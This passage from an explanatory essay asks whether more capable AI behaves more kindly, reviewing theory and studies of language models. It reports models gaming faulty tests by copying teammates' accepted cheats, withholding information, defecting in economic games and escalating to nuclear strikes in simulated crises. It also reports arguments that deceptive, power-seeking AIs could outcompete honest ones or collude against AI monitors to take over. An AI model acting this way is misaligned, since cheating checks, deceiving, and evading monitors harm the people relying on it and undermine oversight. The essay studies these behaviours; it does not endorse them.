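The bigger problem is that the foragers Vallstrom describes share because each may later need the other's help, whereas a superintelligence would have little need for help from humans. Diminishing returns also depend on the goal. A person gains less from a tenth meal in one day than from the first, but an AI that values only the number of paperclips would gain as much from the billionth as from the first.

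Sotala and Yampolskiy describe other evolutionary arguments for moral AI, including one by the writer J. Storrs Hall, who thinks competition would favour AIs with long planning horizons and guaranteed honesty. They reply that a better strategy than honest cooperation is to appear cooperative and cheat when nobody will find out. They also cite studies in which people who felt powerful showed less compassion for others' suffering. Even if AIs learned to cooperate with one another, they might do so to exploit humans.

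In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will make AI morally worse. He expects companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to whichever AIs get results, and AIs that deceive people or gather power will often get better results than scrupulous ones. He also argues that the mechanisms that favour altruism among animals, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, would do little to protect humans, because we are not related to AIs and may have little to offer them.

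Boudry and Friederich, writing partly in reply to Hendrycks, argue that even a ruthless market doesn't select blindly, because buyers can see what they are choosing and won't want a product that turns on them. But they agree with him that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

In Mohseni's model, which of these predictions holds depends on whether selfish AIs lose more to penalties, on average, than well-behaved AIs give up. Suppose that well-behaved AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans, that selfish AIs keep everything, and that AIs with more resources spread faster. If monitors catch 40% of the selfish AIs and take away 20% of their resources, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. This is less than the 10% that well-behaved AIs give up, so selfish AIs spread. If monitors catch 80%, the penalty is 16% and selfish AIs die out.

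The outcome is less secure if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because selfish ones won't report each other. With the same figures, selfish AIs would still die out if they began as a small minority, but they would take over if their share ever exceeded 37.5%. Whether competition favours kindness depends on how well people can detect and punish misbehaviour, and this may become harder as AI improves.

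### Does the orthogonality thesis defeat the argument?

The orthogonality thesis refutes only the claim that a superintelligence must be benevolent. Bostrom says it doesn't make an AI's behaviour unpredictable. He suggests people could predict that behaviour from what the AI's designers intended and managed to build, from a human mind whose motives it had inherited, or from intermediate goals useful to nearly any agent.

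The forum post *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* grants the orthogonality thesis as a logical claim: any combination of intelligence and goals is possible. It still argues for expecting kindness, on the grounds that the thesis is almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligence descended from language models.

A superintelligence would share few of the factors through which intelligence affects behaviour in humans, which weakens the claim that it will *probably* be benevolent. Every study of IQ and crime has been of humans, and Bostrom describes human minds as a small cluster in a much larger space of possible minds. He says the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were almost identical.

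Most of the replies don't use the human correlation. Aaronson does, arguing that knowledge has improved human goals and could improve an AI's. Vallstrom does in part, because he treats human progress as evidence for a law that applies to all evolving minds. The arguments from human text and from domestication rely instead on a claim about how people make AI. If that claim is true, AI could be kind even if clever people were crueller than average, but the gentleness of clever people gives little reason to expect kind AI if the claim is false.

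The human correlation would matter most for an AI copied in detail from a human brain, which might begin with human sympathies and self-control. Bostrom warns that the copying or later improvements could still corrupt its values. A language model might also pick up the correlation from its training text. If people usually portray wise and learned characters as considerate, a model that learns to play a brilliant expert might become more considerate too. But novels and films are also full of evil geniuses, and we can't predict from studies of human IQ which kind of character a model will imitate.

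## Do AI systems behave better as they become more capable?

More capable AI systems don't reliably behave better. Some newer models cooperate more than the ones they replaced, and one never copied a teammate's cheating when given the chance, but other new models act more selfishly. How a company trained a model often seems to matter more than how capable the model is.

Most of the evidence comes from language models playing the economic games that researchers use with people, and some comes from simulated wars and programming work.

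### Does thinking longer make a model more selfish?

Many language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and other hard problems. If intelligence made AI kinder, models would probably be more generous when they reason this way.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found the opposite. They compared four pairs of models, each with one model that used extended reasoning and one that didn't, and ran each model through several one-round games 100 times. In one of these, a public goods game, four players each decide whether to put their money into a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally among them. Each player gets back only half of their own contribution, but if all four contribute, they all double their money.

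| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the pot | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

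Every model was less generous with reasoning, even in the dictator game, which comes closest to measuring benevolence.

However, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave their reasoning models extra training, and that training, rather than reasoning before answering, could have made them more selfish. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the same model with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it still cooperated nearly every time but gave away less money.

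Other tests that switch reasoning on and off within one model also find little effect on cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. Most of these games lasted ten rounds, though, so even a selfish model could have had reason to cooperate.

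The best evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation comes from another of Li and Shirado's experiments. They had GPT-4o break the public goods decision into 15 steps, without retraining it, and its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest". Breaking the decision into steps may have led GPT-4o to treat it as a problem of maximising earnings.

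*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer public goods game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and could join a group whose members rewarded or punished each other. The four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4 on average, and 69% of the time it gave a quarter of its tokens or less.

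But when the same study tested another OpenAI model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning, its average contribution rose with each level, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 to 12.6. The extra reasoning didn't make the group better off, though. At the highest level, each copy earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. The copies probably lost the difference by punishing each other, since each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the victim.

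Li and Shirado also let groups of four models play ten rounds together. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating and earned an average of 3,932 points each, while groups of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by keeping its points while they contributed theirs, but everyone earned less than in groups of GPT-4o alone. Unlike o1, the high-scoring students at Warwick learned to cooperate when doing so earned them more. But the students knew that their game would probably continue, while the models were told only that future interactions were uncertain.

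None of these models could spend what it earned. Language models are also trained on many textbooks that give defection as the correct answer to a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so a model that defects may be treating the game as an exam question. It might behave differently if a real person stood to lose.

### Newer models and older ones

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play repeated games against each other and other players. The models scored well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games where players must coordinate. The scores count points earned, so a selfish player can do well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews later research and concludes that as models become more capable, they move closer to the choices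 game theory predicts for self-interested players.

Affonso's results are less consistent. Among OpenAI's small "mini" models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 38% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 28% for Gemini 2.5 and 57% for Gemini 3. Both companies were making their models more capable, so capability alone can't explain changes in opposite directions.

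Anthropic's models come closest to supporting the optimistic view. The small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and the four larger ones about 70%. Some of that gap arose because the Haiku models met more defectors. They played against other AI models as well as fixed strategies, while the larger models played only against fixed strategies. A substantial gap remains in a fairer comparison, which counts only the moves made just after a partner had cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated on 93% of those moves and Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 69%.

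Affonso concludes that a model's developer is a better predictor of cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation. This pattern is clearest among Anthropic's larger models, whose cooperation rates were all within three percentage points of each other. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54%. But all 25 models scored between 62% and 85% on coordination games, so models with similar strategic skill can differ greatly in how often they cooperate.

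A model can also cooperate more on average and still defect when it has nothing left to gain. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), older and newer models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, and others cooperated only enough to keep the model cooperating while they exploited it. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 54% of rounds overall and the older GPT-4o in 43%. But GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round, when they could no longer respond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in that round, and Gemini 3 did so whenever the researchers had described the partner as cooperative.

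Affonso found a similar contrast in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% and 57% of the time in those rounds. According to Affonso, people usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. Claude might value cooperation for its own sake, or it might just not take into account that the last round is different. The experiment can't rule out the second explanation.

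The newer models understood the games better. De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they were trying to match a hostile partner. The newer ones always cooperated. This is an improvement, but a selfish player would have cooperated too.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found that six recent models, large and small, with and without reasoning, all defected in one-round dilemmas. The researchers had given them selfish goals, so this mostly shows that the models followed instructions. The models cooperated much more when they could sign contracts that moved payments between players, or let a trusted mediator choose for them. These arrangements resemble the courts and trade agreements that helped make people less violent.

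### When helping costs nothing

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models without this incentive. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by other copies. A copy lost nothing by sending information, and every copy had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

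A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for what it needed and always sharing what it had. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. o3 therefore failed mainly because it withheld or delayed information, although it gained nothing by doing so. Models with this problem did much better when they received a small bonus for sharing.

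The results don't establish the title's suggestion that capability makes models less cooperative. When the models only had to answer requests, o3-mini did almost as badly as o3, at 17%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at sharing than the smaller, less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, but with so few models, the true relation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

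### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
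|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Payne had included random accidents that could replace a player's choice with a more extreme one, and these caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. But no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which they did about 7% of the time.

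The models usually predicted each other's moves well. Claude built trust by doing what it had announced when little was at stake, then often went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Foresight and an understanding of other minds helped it win, but they didn't stop it from using nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2's restraint depended on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, where losing became final, it used them every time. Someone who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have thought it peaceful.

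These games can't show whether more capable models are more warlike, because the three models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4, the oldest of them, used tactical nuclear weapons most often. Payne didn't have people play the same games, but he cites an earlier simulation of a US-China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The simulation was also a game to win, and the models may have treated it as one.

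### Cheating at work

The most realistic of these tests concerns programming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, where each agent is one working session of a model. Each agent received a programming problem and some tests to check its code, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told the agent not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

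An agent working alone cheated 7% of the time. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records still cheated.

Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again on a different problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those who hadn't seen one). An early warning from an honest teammate could help. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system hadn't marked the original cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

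Four-fifths of the sessions used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the overall figures mostly describe that model. One experiment varied how many accepted cheats an agent could see, and compared Luna with two other OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% cheated | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

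Again, the newer models didn't all change in the same direction. Compared with GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three, Luna cheated more in every condition, while Terra resisted bad examples better.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved best by far. It saw a cheat that would have been accepted 84 times, and every time it reported the faulty test instead. This is the best example here of a very capable model following a rule that stood in its way. Opus 5.5 understood exactly what was wrong with the test, whereas a weaker model might have followed the rule only because it couldn't work out how to cheat.

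One excellent result doesn't show that capability caused it. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and suggests that differences in training may partly explain its behaviour. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Either Anthropic's models became much more honest between versions, or a model's honesty depends heavily on the details of the test.

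### Knowing what is right and doing it

An AI system's knowledge of moral norms, its scores on moral tests and how it behaves when it has an incentive to break those norms can each change without the others. Similarly, a driver can know the speed limit, pass the written test and still speed when late for work.

More capable models probably know more about morality, since they know more about nearly everything people have written, but models don't always act on what they know. Vaid's agents were all instructed not to cheat, yet the same model cheated either rarely or nearly always, depending on what its teammates had done. Payne's GPT-5.2 knew that sparing civilians matters, and described one nuclear attack as "strictly limited to military targets" while choosing to launch a large nuclear campaign.

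Test scores can change without much change in knowledge. Affonso cites a study by Cheung and colleagues in which training on human feedback made language models more biased towards doing nothing when given moral dilemmas. Their bias was 45 percentage points, compared with 5 for people. The models had presumably learned a cautious way of answering rather than new facts about right and wrong.

Behavior can also improve when the model stays the same. Agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence about the system accepting code that passed the visible tests, and in 4 of 68 when the researchers left that sentence out.

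A model that never breaks rules itself may still help people who do. Affonso reports that AI agents in experiments by Köbis and colleagues carried out dishonest requests 79 to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people. So a model that gets better at following instructions can do more harm as a result, if more of its users ask it to cheat.

### Was it training or intelligence?

As with Thompson's moral-test scores, better conduct in a newer, larger model may come from extra training in good behaviour.

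Suppose, with invented figures, that a small old model breaks a rule in 40% of tests, and a large new one that has had training in good conduct breaks it in 10%. At least three explanations fit:

| | Intelligence improves conduct | Training improves conduct | Training works better on abler models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no conduct training | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Large model, no conduct training | 10% | 40% | 40% |
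| Small model, conduct training | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Large model, conduct training | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first and last rows are the same whichever explanation is right, and they are usually the only ones the public sees. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would also need to test the two middle models. All four would need the same basic training in following instructions, or the untrained ones might fail just because they didn't understand the task.

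The argument from human progress depends on the first explanation. The third explanation is close to Diamandis's view that more intelligent systems are easier to make safe.

De Melo and colleagues propose a narrower test that varies only how much a single model reasons before answering. Existing comparisons of this kind suggest that reasoning has a small or inconsistent effect on cooperation. That counts somewhat against the first explanation, but reasoning for longer is only one part of being more intelligent. A larger model may also have more knowledge and pick up things a smaller one would miss however long it reasoned.

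A fair test also requires that both models be able to misbehave. If only the large one can work out how to cheat, the small one will look more honest than it is. Vaid's method largely avoids this problem, because every agent sees a successful cheat in the record of a teammate's work. Researchers outside the big companies could run the full comparison on open models, since developers often publish these in several sizes and in versions not yet trained to behave well.
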